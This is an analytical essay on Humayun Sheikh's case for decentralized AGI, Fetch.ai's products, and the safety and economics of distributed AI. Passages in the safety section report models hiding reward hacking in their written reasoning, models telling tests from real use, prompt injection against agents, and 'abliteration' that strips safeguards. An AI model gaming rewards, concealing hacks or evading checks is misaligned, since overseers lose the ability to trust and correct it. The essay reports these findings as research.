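# Humayun Sheikh's case for decentralized AGI against Big Tech control

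## What is Sheikh's case against Big Tech control, and how did it change from 2023 to 2025?

Humayun Sheikh is the founder and chief executive of Fetch.ai, a company in Cambridge, England, that builds AI agents. These agents carry out tasks for a person or company, such as booking a flight. Sheikh argues that advanced AI should run on open infrastructure that many parties share, and that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft should not control it. He applies this argument to current products and to two kinds of AI that Fetch.ai and its partners hope to build: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can, and superintelligence, which far exceeds people at those tasks.

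Sheikh has made his case mostly in interviews and company announcements, to audiences including travel companies, academics and cryptocurrency investors, so his argument has to be pieced together. Some of the combative language around it comes from a business partner, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

### From DeepMind to Fetch.ai

Sheikh came to Britain from Pakistan as a student, trained as a computer scientist and went into the video game industry. He met Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Pioneer of artificial intelligence technology and challenging domains*.

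Sheikh was an early investor in DeepMind, though accounts differ on how early. In VentureBeat's *The Google Search of AI agents*, a November 2025 interview, he says he was its first investor and one of the first five people there. UKTN's *Cambridge-based Fetch.ai by DeepMind pioneers scores £3.6M for developing decentralised AI* (2021) called him an early investor who helped the laboratory commercialize its technology. That commercial work matters more to his argument than whether he invested first. Sheikh says he came away wanting to break AI into smaller components that ordinary people and small firms could use.

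The sale to Google also showed him that training AI models was expensive and that Google had the computing power to do it. His stated regret was about the price. He told VentureBeat that the sale was "a good exit" but that the team could have held out for more. He did not say there that he had objected to Google as an owner, and he does not describe leaving over the ethics of corporate control.

Sheikh used his proceeds to start work on what became Fetch.ai in 2015. VentureBeat dates the company's founding to 2017, while others say 2018. His co-founders were Toby Simpson, DeepMind's former head of software design, and Thomas Hain, a machine learning professor at Sheffield. By 2018 Sheikh was already making his core complaint. *AI, machine learning, blockchain*, Pamela Whitby's article for the travel industry, quoted him as saying that only companies with huge stores of data and large sums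 to invest could run effective AI. He said a neutral system open to everyone was "currently impossible". He wanted to build one modeled on the internet, which nobody owns and which people make money from by selling services on top of it.

### What "decentralized" can mean

In decentralized AI, many parties share the computing, the ownership or the decision-making. One of these can be shared without the others. A company that rents computers in forty countries can still make every decision in one boardroom, so it spreads only the computing. A listed company may have a million owners but a single management. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, but its developer alone chose how to train it.

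Fetch.ai decentralizes mainly through a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep and no single party owns. People use it to trade tokens, digital units that serve for payment, investment or voting. Fetch.ai's token is called FET. Putting an AI system's transactions on a blockchain distributes the record-keeping. It distributes ownership only if the tokens carry a claim on something valuable, and decision-making only if token holders get a binding vote. Sheikh tends to use "decentralized" for all three, and much of the change in his case between 2023 and 2025 is in which one he emphasizes.

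### The argument in April 2024

Sheikh's fullest statement is an hour-long podcast conversation, Thinking Crypto's *Humayun Sheikh Interview* (2024), released on 24 April. The timing explains some of the tone. Four weeks earlier, Fetch.ai had announced that it would merge its token with those of SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol to form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI Alliance), with Sheikh as chairman. Token holders were still voting on the plan when he spoke.

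Sheikh's argument starts with the cost of training large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to understand and produce language. Training one takes a great deal of computing power, which Google already owns through its cloud business. He also saw data as an advantage for big companies. He told Thinking Crypto that when someone builds and deploys a model, the benefit flows back to whoever has the data to use it, generally a big corporation. He therefore considered LLMs "a big boys game" that would come down to "three or four people". He thought nobody could train a large general model properly without the backing of a company like Microsoft, Google or Nvidia, and he expected these models to become commodities that big companies sold in a package with their cloud services.

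Sheikh argued that a small company that wanted to make a difference should "sit above it". His example was a trip from London to Paris. An LLM can write beautifully about how romantic Paris will be, but the traveler needs to know whether to pack warm clothes and needs somebody to order the cab. At the time, travelers had to book hotels and flights through sites such as Booking.com, because Google's search returned thousands of web pages and left the work to the user. Sheikh wanted agents to do that work. Each agent would connect to an existing booking system or database, and Fetch.ai's software would find and combine the agents that a request needed.

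Once large numbers of agents act for large numbers of people, somebody has to keep track of what the agents did and who owes whom, and Sheikh gives that job to the blockchain. He granted that one big company could technically keep the record just as well, but he preferred a system that "the communities can manage".

Of the other alliance members, Ocean Protocol would handle data and SingularityNET would do research toward AGI. A developer could then use everything with a single token.

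This was a reasonable explanation in 2024 of why small firms struggle to train frontier models, but it is a weaker argument that Big Tech will have control. If several companies sell nearly identical models, a firm that builds on them can switch suppliers when one raises its prices, so no supplier has much power over it. Suppliers have strong power only if their models stay different or they act together, and Sheikh did not argue that either would happen. Building on top of the models also leaves their training with the same three or four companies.

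He also made a shorter, separate argument about safety. He said the biggest danger in AI was that large corporations would control it and "get it wrong" without meaning to. He cited a recent unintended failure of Google's picture and video software and asked listeners to imagine the same kind of mistake in an AGI that teaches and assesses itself. Under centralized control, he said, "nobody can see it". On the alliance's system, the blockchain would show whose data went into training and which agent took which action, and a regulator could look in at any time.

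This is an argument for visibility, not for decentralization in any of its three meanings. A single company could provide visibility by opening its records to a regulator, and a network of thousands could fail to provide it by keeping poor records. Sheikh partly conceded this when asked about using blockchains to trace where online content comes from. He said one could do that centrally too, "but then who controls it is the question". He did not say who would have the authority on the alliance's system to stop an AGI that had gone wrong.

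AGI did not seem to be his main worry either. When the host asked which downsides of AI kept him up at night, Sheikh talked about telephones replacing telegrams, programmers with less to do and drama series that need no actors, and concluded that people would adapt. A few minutes later he named as his favorite book Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a study of how machines that outthink people might escape human control.

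Sheikh acknowledged weaknesses in his own side's approach. He said decentralization is "a lot tougher to do" because decisions are slow and somebody has to connect many separate systems. He also said that blockchains are cumbersome and that people would not adopt the alliance's technology unless it became at least as efficient as a centralized company's. He claimed that Fetch.ai's decentralized product was attracting more interest than its centralized one because customers wanted to keep control of their data, though he gave no numbers. He said that students could not earn money from their models on a centralized system, then immediately conceded that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was a good example of one.

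Sceptics often call blockchain-based AI a solution in search of a problem, and the Solana Foundation's *Does the Internet Really Need Blockchain-Based AI?* presents Sheikh as the person to answer them. On Thinking Crypto, he said the same of cryptocurrency in general and offered AI as the missing problem. This gives the cryptocurrency industry a good reason to want AI, but it is weaker support for the claim that AI needs cryptocurrency. Sheikh admitted to being "biased to my own space".

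Sheikh thought some people would prefer centralized systems and others would not. He wanted an alternative to be available, but he did not predict that it would win.

### From middlemen to Big Tech to the "Google of agents"

A year earlier, Sheikh's opponent had instead been the platforms that charge commission for finding customers. Around 2023, Fetch.ai joined a business program at Imperial College London. Silverman's *Imperial AI initiative I-X to collaborate with Fetch.ai on 'new AI economy'* describes the company's plan for what it called a "new AI economy", in which customers would type a request into a chat window and agents would book the flight or house cleaner from whichever provider suited the customer best. In Jones and Silverman's *Fetch.ai embeds itself in I-X community at intro event*, Sheikh tells the Imperial researchers that drivers and holiday landlords could trade "without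 paying significant commission rates" to the platforms.

He had said much the same in 2018, when he told Whitby that a site like Airbnb added about 10% to the consumer's cost and a decentralized system would add 0.1%. That argument was about middlemen having too much power and did not involve AGI. Sheikh still gave middlemen a role, since they could vouch for suppliers that customers did not yet trust.

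The merger announcement of 27 March 2024 shifted the target to the large AI companies. Goertzel, the head of SingularityNET, said the combined token network would have "greater power to take on Big Tech" and called for an "open, democratic and decentralized" release of AGI and superintelligence. CryptoSlate's *Fetch, Ocean, SingularityNET tokens merge into single ASI token* paraphrases a milder claim from Sheikh, that the merger could support ethical standards and transparency, and so a more democratic and trustworthy AI. Both men were promoting the same token and their aims overlapped, but Goertzel wanted to shift the industry's center of gravity, while Sheikh, a month later, was content with an alternative.

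Sheikh's emphasis shifted to ownership in February 2025. In *Fetch.ai Inc. Introduces ASI-1 Mini* (2025), the announcement of the company's own language model, he promised "a new era of community-owned AI". Holders of cryptocurrency would invest in models, help to train them and share in the proceeds, so that the value stayed with "those who fuel its growth". This promise of a share in the models' profits was new, and it went further than the April 2024 interview, in which he had talked about access to AI, records and who manages the system.

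By June he sounded more impatient with his own industry. A popular idea among cryptocurrency investors was that AI agents would soon band together in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups run by blockchain code and members' votes. In Benzinga's *AI Agent Collectives, DAOs Are Overhyped Crypto Narrative, CEO Says*, the interviewer asked Sheikh whether this was near, and he answered, "No, I'm not sold on it." He said people were using the story to raise money and engineers were building complicated solutions to a problem that did not exist.

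The remark is consistent with his earlier case, in which he never called for machines to govern themselves. But it means that people would have to make the shared decisions, and he did not describe how.

Sheikh's view of regulation, or at least its subject, had also shifted. In 2024 he wanted regulators to be able to watch the training of a superintelligence. In 2025 he was talking about agents that book restaurants, and thought existing e-commerce law was enough for them. He advised against connecting agents to power grids or medical systems, and wanted their independence to grow in small steps. He also forecast that within twelve months every website, business and service would have an agent to represent it. LeoDex's *Fetch.AI Launches Full Agentic Infrastructure With Your Personal AI* put Fetch.ai's directory at 2.7 million agents in mid-2026, far fewer than one for every business and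 website. Sheikh himself says that 90% of AI agents never get used.

In August 2025 Sheikh described Fetch.ai's product as "a search engine, a search infrastructure", according to FXStreet's *Fetch.ai CEO Humayun Sheikh challenges crypto hype, calls for "substance over memecoins"* (2025). In November Fetch.ai launched ASI:One, a personal assistant that remembers a user's preferences and passes tasks to agents, and a service that verifies which agents belong to a brand such as Hilton or Nike. Describing the directory behind it to VentureBeat, Sheikh said it was "like DNS for agents", referring to the domain name system that lets computers find websites, and that Fetch.ai was "building the Google of agents".

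The two ambitions are very different, because the domain name system is shared infrastructure run by many organizations, while Google is a private company that decides which results people see first. An open directory that accepts agents from any developer, as Fetch.ai's does, resembles the domain name system, but a company that checks identities and has already reserved thousands of brand names on its own platform looks more like Google. Sheikh's model in 2018 was a network without an owner, but by the end of 2025 one of his two models was Google.

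The company has kept the older language alongside the new. Its post *The Dawn of the Age of Agents*, from the same November, describes intelligence moving from centralized platforms to networks of agents and puts Sheikh at the center of the shift. But in *Back, Smarter, Faster, Agent-ier Than Ever*, a relaunch post of January 2026, Fetch.ai again compared itself to Google and said it now served consumers and businesses as well as developers. In 2026 it also advertised ASI:One at a trade fair, the Great British Business Show, whose *ASI:One* listing calls the product "your personal AI".

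Sheikh has added little in public in 2026 on who should control AGI, though Fetch.ai's *AI Agent Conference 2026* notice lists him on the program of a 4 May conference on agents in New York, which the company sponsored. LeoDex reported that Fetch.ai opened a platform the same month on which agents can create and trade tokens. This does not contradict what Sheikh told Benzinga about DAOs, because a token is not a self-governing collective. It is harder to reconcile with his statement in the same interview that the industry needed to get beyond speculation.

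### A game for three or four people

In April 2024 Sheikh advised small companies to leave the big models to the big companies. Ten months later Fetch.ai had its own language model. It seems that either he had changed his mind or training had become cheap enough for small companies.

Two things he said in 2024 reduce the contradiction. He expected techniques to improve until training needed less computing power and data, so "three or four people" described only the situation at the time. He also said that developers would still have to train many specialist models, each for a particular kind of knowledge or action, even if they never built a large general one. A model built to direct agents fits that description well.

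There is less evidence for the cheaper-training explanation than one might expect. Fetch.ai's headline figure for ASI-1 Mini is that it works on just two GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, but that is the hardware needed to run the finished model, not to train it. *Fetch.ai Inc. Introduces ASI-1 Mini* gives no training cost. It also doesn't say whether the company trained the model from scratch or adapted somebody else's open-weight model. Adapting one costs far less and would not have contradicted Sheikh's point about the three or four.

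Sheikh explained the decision to VentureBeat in almost the same words he had used to state his position in 2024. "One large model isn't enough — you need specialists," he said, and so Fetch.ai had built one "tuned specifically for agentic systems". He did not mention cost.

So Sheikh probably did not reverse himself, but Fetch.ai's advertising presented the company as a competitor to the largest AI developers. It called ASI-1 Mini the "foundational layer" of the company's system, said the model performed on a par with leading LLMs and offered cryptocurrency holders a share in "foundational AI models". Sheikh was much more modest when he spoke to Benzinga four months later. He said open models did not have to beat OpenAI: "We just need to be available as well." A small company can meet that standard, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would still control their own models, including any AGI they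 built, which was the danger he had warned about in 2024.

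## Would decentralized infrastructure make AGI safer?

Sheikh warned in April 2024 that a large corporation might unintentionally get AGI wrong. That September, in a written interview with the cryptocurrency news site Cointelegraph, he gave a separate reason for thinking decentralized AI safer. He argued that attacks and outages threaten any AI that depends on a central cloud, while a network of independent computers keeps running when one of them fails. He wants AI to have no single point of failure, a component whose breakdown stops the whole system. This argument is about distributing the computing, regardless of who owns the system or makes its decisions.

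He had made a similar point about attackers that March, as the guest on Epicenter's podcast episode *Fetch AI* (2024). When somebody objected that agents could get hacked, the reply, evidently his, was that they could, but "every agent will have to be hacked", much as a thief would have to break into every wallet separately.

In the Cointelegraph interview, Sheikh also conceded that independent nodes are hard to coordinate and that standards are harder to enforce without central oversight. The point about standards is the bigger concession, because a safety rule that nobody can enforce doesn't protect anyone, whereas poor coordination makes a system slow and clumsy.

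### Three servers and one bug

Spare computers make a system more reliable, but how much they help depends on what the computers have in common. In a made-up example, a service runs on three servers, each down 1% of the time, and any one of them can keep the service going. If the servers fail independently, all three are down together 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or one millionth of the time.

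Now suppose that all three run the same software, and that a fault in it has a 0.1% chance of stopping them all. The chance of total failure becomes about 0.001 + 0.000001, or 0.1001%, roughly a thousand times higher. Three servers are still about ten times as reliable as one, but adding more would barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the software.

Fetch.ai's agents share infrastructure. In *Fetch.ai Inc. Introduces ASI-1 Mini*, the company called its language model the system's "central intelligence and orchestration point" and planned to host the agents on its own marketplace, Agentverse. An attacker who got into the model or the marketplace might affect many agents without hacking them individually.

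Agents that use the same language model also share its weaknesses. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. Text that fools one agent will probably fool others built on the same model. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that these attacks were succeeding less often, but that sophisticated attackers with ten tries still got past safeguards about half the time.

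Many attackers don't need to compromise every agent. Shutting a network down requires stopping all of it, but stealing a customer's data requires only one node that holds a copy. In the illustration, the chance that at least one of the three servers fails is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, three times the risk with a single server. A server going down does little harm, since the other two take over, but extra servers that each hold the data make a leak more likely.

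### More copies of the same goals

This arithmetic is the same whatever the AI is trying to do. The alignment problem, which Epicenter lists among the topics of Sheikh's episode, is how to get an AI to pursue the goals people want. Extra computers do not help solve it. In terms of the illustration, a model with harmful goals is the shared fault. If a thousand nodes run copies of it, every copy has those goals, and when one node breaks, the other 999 keep running.

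The resilience that Sheikh values becomes a drawback if a model proves dangerous and people need to stop it quickly and everywhere, because a network that survives attacks and outages may also survive attempts to shut it down. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists, among the defenses against AI-enabled cyberattacks, automated shutdowns that isolate infected systems while backups keep critical operations going. This defense requires both spare capacity and a way to shut systems down, and Sheikh's argument about nodes provides only the spare capacity.

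Having many organizations build AI also makes safety harder to coordinate. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), a DeepMind co-founder who works at Microsoft, argued that people would have to contain and align a self-improving superintelligence "constantly, in perpetuity", and that every commercial laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part. He added that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer about how to guarantee its safety.

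This gives Sheikh some support, because one of the companies he criticizes is admitting that they do not know how to make superintelligence safe. It is also a reason to worry about having many developers. If three developers each had an independent 1% chance of releasing a dangerous superintelligence, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 3%. With a hundred such developers, it would be about 63%. These numbers are invented too, and a hundred small developers might build weaker systems or catch one another's mistakes. But anyone who wants many developers to build AGI has to show that something like this would happen.

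### The argument for spreading control

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel makes a fuller safety case for decentralization than Sheikh's argument about nodes. He denies that decentralization is automatically safe. He thinks its safety depends on seven conditions, including whether AGI will need giant computers that governments can watch, whether people can see what the AGI is doing, whether someone can copy it and run it alone, and whether those in charge are both well-meaning and competent.

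He objects to a single owner because of its motives. A company exists to earn money for its shareholders and a state to preserve its own power, so either will treat human welfare as a constraint on its main goal. A network that many people govern would pursue a mix of their aims, which he expects to be closer to the general good. Outsiders could also inspect it. Goertzel compares thousands of independent observers to an immune system and trusts them to find faults that one company's testers would miss.

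There is evidence that those testers need help. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer may release a model without noticing a dangerous ability. Outside scrutiny has also produced useful work. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, independent researchers could do safety research on a system close to the frontier. Singh, Lu and colleagues argue in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, an MIT Media Lab paper, that distributing responsibility and control makes it less likely that one compromised component will cause a catastrophe.

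A company that allows inspections can later stop them. If control is genuinely shared, no single owner can close the records or quietly turn the system against everyone else. This advantage comes from sharing decisions about the system, not from spreading its computing across many machines.

Goertzel's argument doesn't easily apply to what Fetch.ai sells. He has in mind his own project, Hyperon, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning in steps that people can read. He calls the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's LLMs, "pretty much a black box". ASI-1 Mini is an LLM, so the part of his argument that depends on readable reasoning doesn't apply to it.

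The AI company Anthropic wants governments and laboratories to be able to pause AI development and to check that others have paused too. Goertzel replies that this could work only if AGI needs huge, visible data centers, and that Hyperon will run on ordinary scattered machines. Nobody could then enforce a pause, so he concludes that people should choose the safest kind of decentralized system. But if Hyperon is what removes the need for data centers, his own project would have made a pause unenforceable, and he would be asking everyone else to accept that result.

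He acknowledges other weaknesses. Whoever holds a model's weights can train away its safeguards. He hopes that a stolen copy of his system would be much less capable, because its abilities would depend on the live network, but he grants that a determined state might rebuild enough of them. He also imagines terrorists using an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the full network to design a bioweapon. To prevent an attack, the network would have to detect and contain every such attempt. He admits that wealthy token holders could gain control of the network's votes, and that his colleagues have no proven way to prevent it.

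### A developer who can withdraw the model

The alternative is one identifiable organization that can watch how people use a model and step in. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that people reach a closed model through its developer's interface, so the developer can see who is using it for what, and can update, restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model, by contrast, is a file that others can change and pass on, and nobody can recall it.

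Safeguards are also easier to remove from a model that people can download. Developers often put some of them in separate software that checks requests and answers, and anyone running a private copy can leave that software out. Further training can weaken the model's own refusals, and some people strip them out, which they call "abliteration". Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, tested how readily closed and open-weight models would help terrorists and how much practical help they gave. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, the pilot results were generally poor, and the abliterated models had almost no guardrails left.

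Bengio's 2026 assessment also found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026). The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* acknowledges that open weights enable research and widen access, but treats their release as impossible to contain afterwards.

The law can also hold an identifiable developer responsible. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed a European Union code of practice that commits them to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If a company finds after release that its safeguards are too weak, it can strengthen them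 for every user of a closed model, but with an open-weight model the changes reach only people who download the new version.

This case also has a weakness, because withdrawing a dangerous model may not give a company lasting control over the danger. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, withdrawing a model delays the danger by some months, until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Those months could be valuable for repairing software or preparing vaccines.

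A developer may choose not to withdraw a profitable model, and many of the rules on withdrawal are voluntary. A developer is safer than an open network only if somebody can hold it to account, which is a fair part of Sheikh's complaint about Big Tech.

The evidence on open weights applies only partly to Sheikh's plan, because a decentralized network does not have to publish its model. It applies more as the network spreads the work of running the model, since a node that runs a whole model normally needs a copy of its weights, which its operator could keep or leak. Encryption can in principle let computers work on data that their operators cannot read, but Singh and colleagues consider current methods too slow for uses such as real-time medical diagnosis. A network might instead split the model among nodes or lock it inside special hardware, but each approach needs its own protection.

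Singh and his co-authors also support Sheikh's concession about standards. They expect malicious participants to be harder to stop without an overseeing authority, since anonymous members could feed in false data or plant hidden faults in a shared model without being held responsible. They propose well-resourced "super-nodes" to enforce the rules. This might work, but it would give some nodes more power than others, and the network's members would have to decide who runs the super-nodes.

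The launch of ASI-1 Mini did not test these arguments. Fetch.ai offered the model through a website and did not announce a download of the weights. That makes it a closed model under the Combating Terrorism Center's definition, and Fetch.ai could restrict or withdraw it, as other companies can with their closed models. A closed model may be the safer choice, but it is not the decentralized system that Sheikh's safety argument describes.

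### Does written reasoning open the black box?

Fetch.ai has made another safety argument, in the company's words and not Sheikh's. It concerns the black-box problem, which is that people often cannot tell why an AI model produced an answer. The ASI-1 Mini announcement gives the example of a medical tool that predicts a disease without identifying the factors behind the prediction. Fetch.ai says its model reasons in many steps throughout a task, correcting itself as it goes, and so gives "more explainable outputs", but the company admits that this "doesn't entirely eliminate the opacity".

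Whether decentralized infrastructure helps depends on whether a model's written reasoning is a good guide to what the model did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a worrying result from a small training run, separate from any production model, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google was looking for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

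Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that, over the course of training, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% rarer. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the omissions.

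At the end of the run, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks, so Fetch.ai is right that visible steps are better than none. But a reader would have seen fewer and fewer warnings as the behavior got worse. The result comes from one small run under one kind of pressure, and it does not show that ASI-1's reasoning is misleading. Fetch.ai would have to test that, and its announcement reports no such test. The announcement also does not disclose whether the company rewarded or penalized ASI-1's reasoning during training. Google's result suggests that a buyer in healthcare or finance should ask about this first.

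Putting the reasoning on a blockchain would not solve this. A blockchain can show that nobody altered an explanation after the model wrote it, but the original explanation may have been incomplete. A record of actions is better evidence, because if an agent has paid for a flight, the record shows the payment regardless of what the agent wrote about it. In April 2024, Sheikh proposed recording which agent took which action. A regulator would learn more from that record than from the reasoning Fetch.ai advertises, but only after the agent had acted.

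## Would it widen access to AI and share its value more fairly?

Sheikh claims that small firms could compete with companies like OpenAI and Google if they shared computing power, and that people who help build a model should own part of it. A project can achieve either of these without the other. For example, a cooperative might rent out cheap GPUs without giving its customers a stake in anything. A company might also sell shares in its model to thousands of people and still charge the public whatever it liked.

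The two aims can also conflict. If a group publishes its model's weights, anyone with the hardware can run the model, so the group will struggle to charge for it and its part-owners will own little of value. If the group keeps the weights private, it can charge, but access depends on its prices, as it does with OpenAI.

ASI-1 Mini, a language model Fetch.ai launched in February 2025, is a good test because the company promised both cheaper AI and a share for its community.

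### A closed model at the center

*Fetch.ai Inc. Introduces ASI-1 Mini* describes Fetch.ai's plan for a system with three layers. ASI-1 Mini is the central model, which takes the user's request and directs the work. A marketplace offers specialist models for tasks that need them. Agents then carry out actions such as updating a database or making a booking. For example, a user could ask ASI-1 Mini for a table for four on Friday, and an agent would reserve it.

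The clearest way for outsiders to take part was to build agents, which Fetch.ai said developers could charge for. That could provide a useful income, but it wouldn't in itself make developers part-owners of the platform.

Fetch.ai does not appear to have released the central model's weights. In its guide *Introduction to ASI-1 Mini*, it told developers to open an account and get a key that lets their software send requests to the model. Its public demonstration on Hugging Face, *ASI1-mini*, consists of a readme and a program of less than 4 kilobytes, far too small to contain a language model. In June 2025 the Dubai company Solidus AI Tech (2025) added Fetch.ai's ASI:One model to its own marketplace and called it "proprietary". Fetch.ai's later developer documentation describes ASI-1 Mini as the fastest and cheapest of three ASI:One models.

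It is less clear who trained ASI-1 Mini. Fetch.ai launched it, but the ASI Alliance credits itself with developing it. The launch announcement omits the training team, the hardware and the number of parameters. If a community had pooled its computers to train the model, Fetch.ai would presumably have advertised it.

### Cheap to run, expensive to train

Two GPUs may be enough to run ASI-1 Mini, as Fetch.ai advertised, but training a model takes far more computation, mainly because of the amount of text involved. An LLM does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each word fragment it processes. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to calculate how to correct each parameter, and it repeats this for a trillion fragments or more.

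A model with 10 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹³ operations to produce an answer of 1,000 text fragments. Training it on a trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²² operations, as many as producing 3 billion such answers. A firm that can easily afford to run this model may still be far from able to train it.

Low running costs are still valuable, since most firms want to use models rather than build them. But the savings go first to whoever holds the model's weights. For ASI-1 Mini, that was apparently Fetch.ai, so customers gained only if the company charged them less. Fetch.ai also advertised "8x greater hardware efficiency" without naming the model it was using for comparison.

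### How to send 20 gigabytes

Small firms that want to train a large model together have to link computers in different places over slow connections. In the simplest method, every computer holds a full copy of the model and works on its own batch of text. After each batch, or step, it produces a list of corrections, one for every parameter. The computers exchange their lists and apply the average, so the copies stay identical.

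Each list has one number for every parameter in the model. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that comes to 20 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Over a run of 100,000 steps, each computer would spend five years on sending alone. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

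Engineers have made this much more practical by exchanging corrections less often and compressing them. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant trained alone for 30 steps before sharing the combined result. Participants sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 corrections, each rounded to two bits, with another 12 bits to show its position. Each participant saved most of what it had left out and added it to the next list, so small corrections could build up until they were large enough to send.

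This makes the list about 146 times smaller than with four-byte numbers, or 73 times smaller than with the two-byte numbers in the example. Sending it takes 22 seconds instead of 27 minutes and happens once every 30 steps, so the total sending time falls from five years to about 20 hours. Each computer also needs time to download the other participants' corrections.

When computers train separately, their versions of the model diverge, and averaging them gives a slightly worse result. Experiments with a related method suggest that using eight computers this way is like losing a third of their computing power. Epoch AI extrapolates this trend to a sixfold penalty at 10,000 computers, though nobody has tested it at that scale.

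### The largest runs over the internet

Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion word fragments. When Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026, it was the largest model trained collaboratively over the internet. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. It did worse on some other tests, but Meta's model was trained on nearly twice as much text. So the method works, although LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models.

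Anyone could join the run without permission, but participants were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-center GPUs. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which describes the compression method, gives a maximum of 20 participants at a time. That opens training to well-equipped small companies, but hardly to the public. The run also relied on a validator to select whose corrections to use in each round, and on one company, Cloudflare, for storage.

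Pluralis Research made it easier to take part with ordinary hardware. *Agora* (2026) describes how it trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters for 40 days on 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, whose owners could join and leave freely. Pluralis split the model among the machines, so none of them needed enough memory for all of it. The run was 63% as efficient as a data center with Nvidia's H100 chips. That is a modest loss if the machines would otherwise have sat idle, but the run used only about an eighteenth as much computing as Covenant-72B's training.

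Both were tiny by the leading companies' standards. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not close that gap. At six operations per parameter per fragment, it took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for those earlier runs.

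The gap might still shrink. Training runs over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the methods could probably work at frontier scale, but doubts anyone will gather enough hardware to do it this decade.

The alliance has the same problem. Goertzel has admitted that it had far less hardware than OpenAI or Google. Fetch.ai had raised about $60 million and employed 70 people by November 2025, according to VentureBeat.

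Large companies can use distributed training too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from runs in which a large company links its own data centers, as Google has done for Gemini while keeping full control.

A small firm might do better by needing less computing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. DeepSeek did this without a token or a network of volunteers. Even so, Epoch AI considers a shortage of computing "a huge handicap" because it limits a company's experiments and the number of customers it can serve.

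### The plan for community ownership

Sheikh promised shared ownership three months before ASI-1 Mini appeared. In *ASI Alliance Revolutionizes AI Earning with ASI* (2024), the alliance announced a program called ASI: Train. People would stake FET, locking up their tokens to support a model, and in return would own part of that model through a structure like a DAO. They could then trade their shares, as investors trade stakes in a start-up. Sheikh said this would let individuals "support groundbreaking technology and share value creation".

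The first model was to be Cortex, which would control robots in factories, mines and warehouses. The alliance said training would start in December 2024 and take 12 to 14 weeks, and staking would open in mid-December. Before training had begun, it forecast revenue of more than $10 million a year and valued the model at roughly $100 million.

By February 2025 Fetch.ai was using the name Cortex for a collection of models centered on language, including ASI-1 Mini. The launch announcement did not mention the robotics model, and it gave no percentages, dates or legal terms for its promise that the community could "invest, train and own" models.

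There seems to be no public record of anyone receiving a share in Cortex or ASI-1 Mini, or being paid from either. ASI Alliance's *ASI &lt;TRAIN/&gt;*, a documentation page still online in May 2026, describes models "trained and owned by the community" but lists no models, owners or payouts. A private arrangement might exist, but a program meant to attract the public would normally publish its results.

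Fetch.ai has meanwhile begun to use the language of ownership to describe a personal assistant rather than a stake in it. *Back, Smarter, Faster, Agent-ier Than Ever* advertised ASI:One as "An AI That's Actually Yours". VentureBeat reported that users own the preferences the assistant stores about them and that Fetch.ai keeps each user's preferences separate. Control over personal data is worth having, but it gives users much less than a share in the company's models would.

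### Who gains from a token?

The ownership plan would have rewarded people for staking FET, not for helping to build a model. Suppose an investor stakes $10,000 of FET in a model, while a teacher who owns no FET spends a month correcting its training data. Under the plan the alliance announced, the investor would become a part-owner. The teacher would get a share only if somebody paid for the work in FET and the teacher then staked it. Sheikh did not explain how to divide a model's value between people who supply money and people who supply data, computing or labor.

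The alliance also planned to spend part of Cortex's revenue on "earn and burn". Burning tokens means destroying them, which makes the remaining ones scarcer and tends to support their price. This would have benefited every holder of FET, including recent buyers with no involvement in Cortex.

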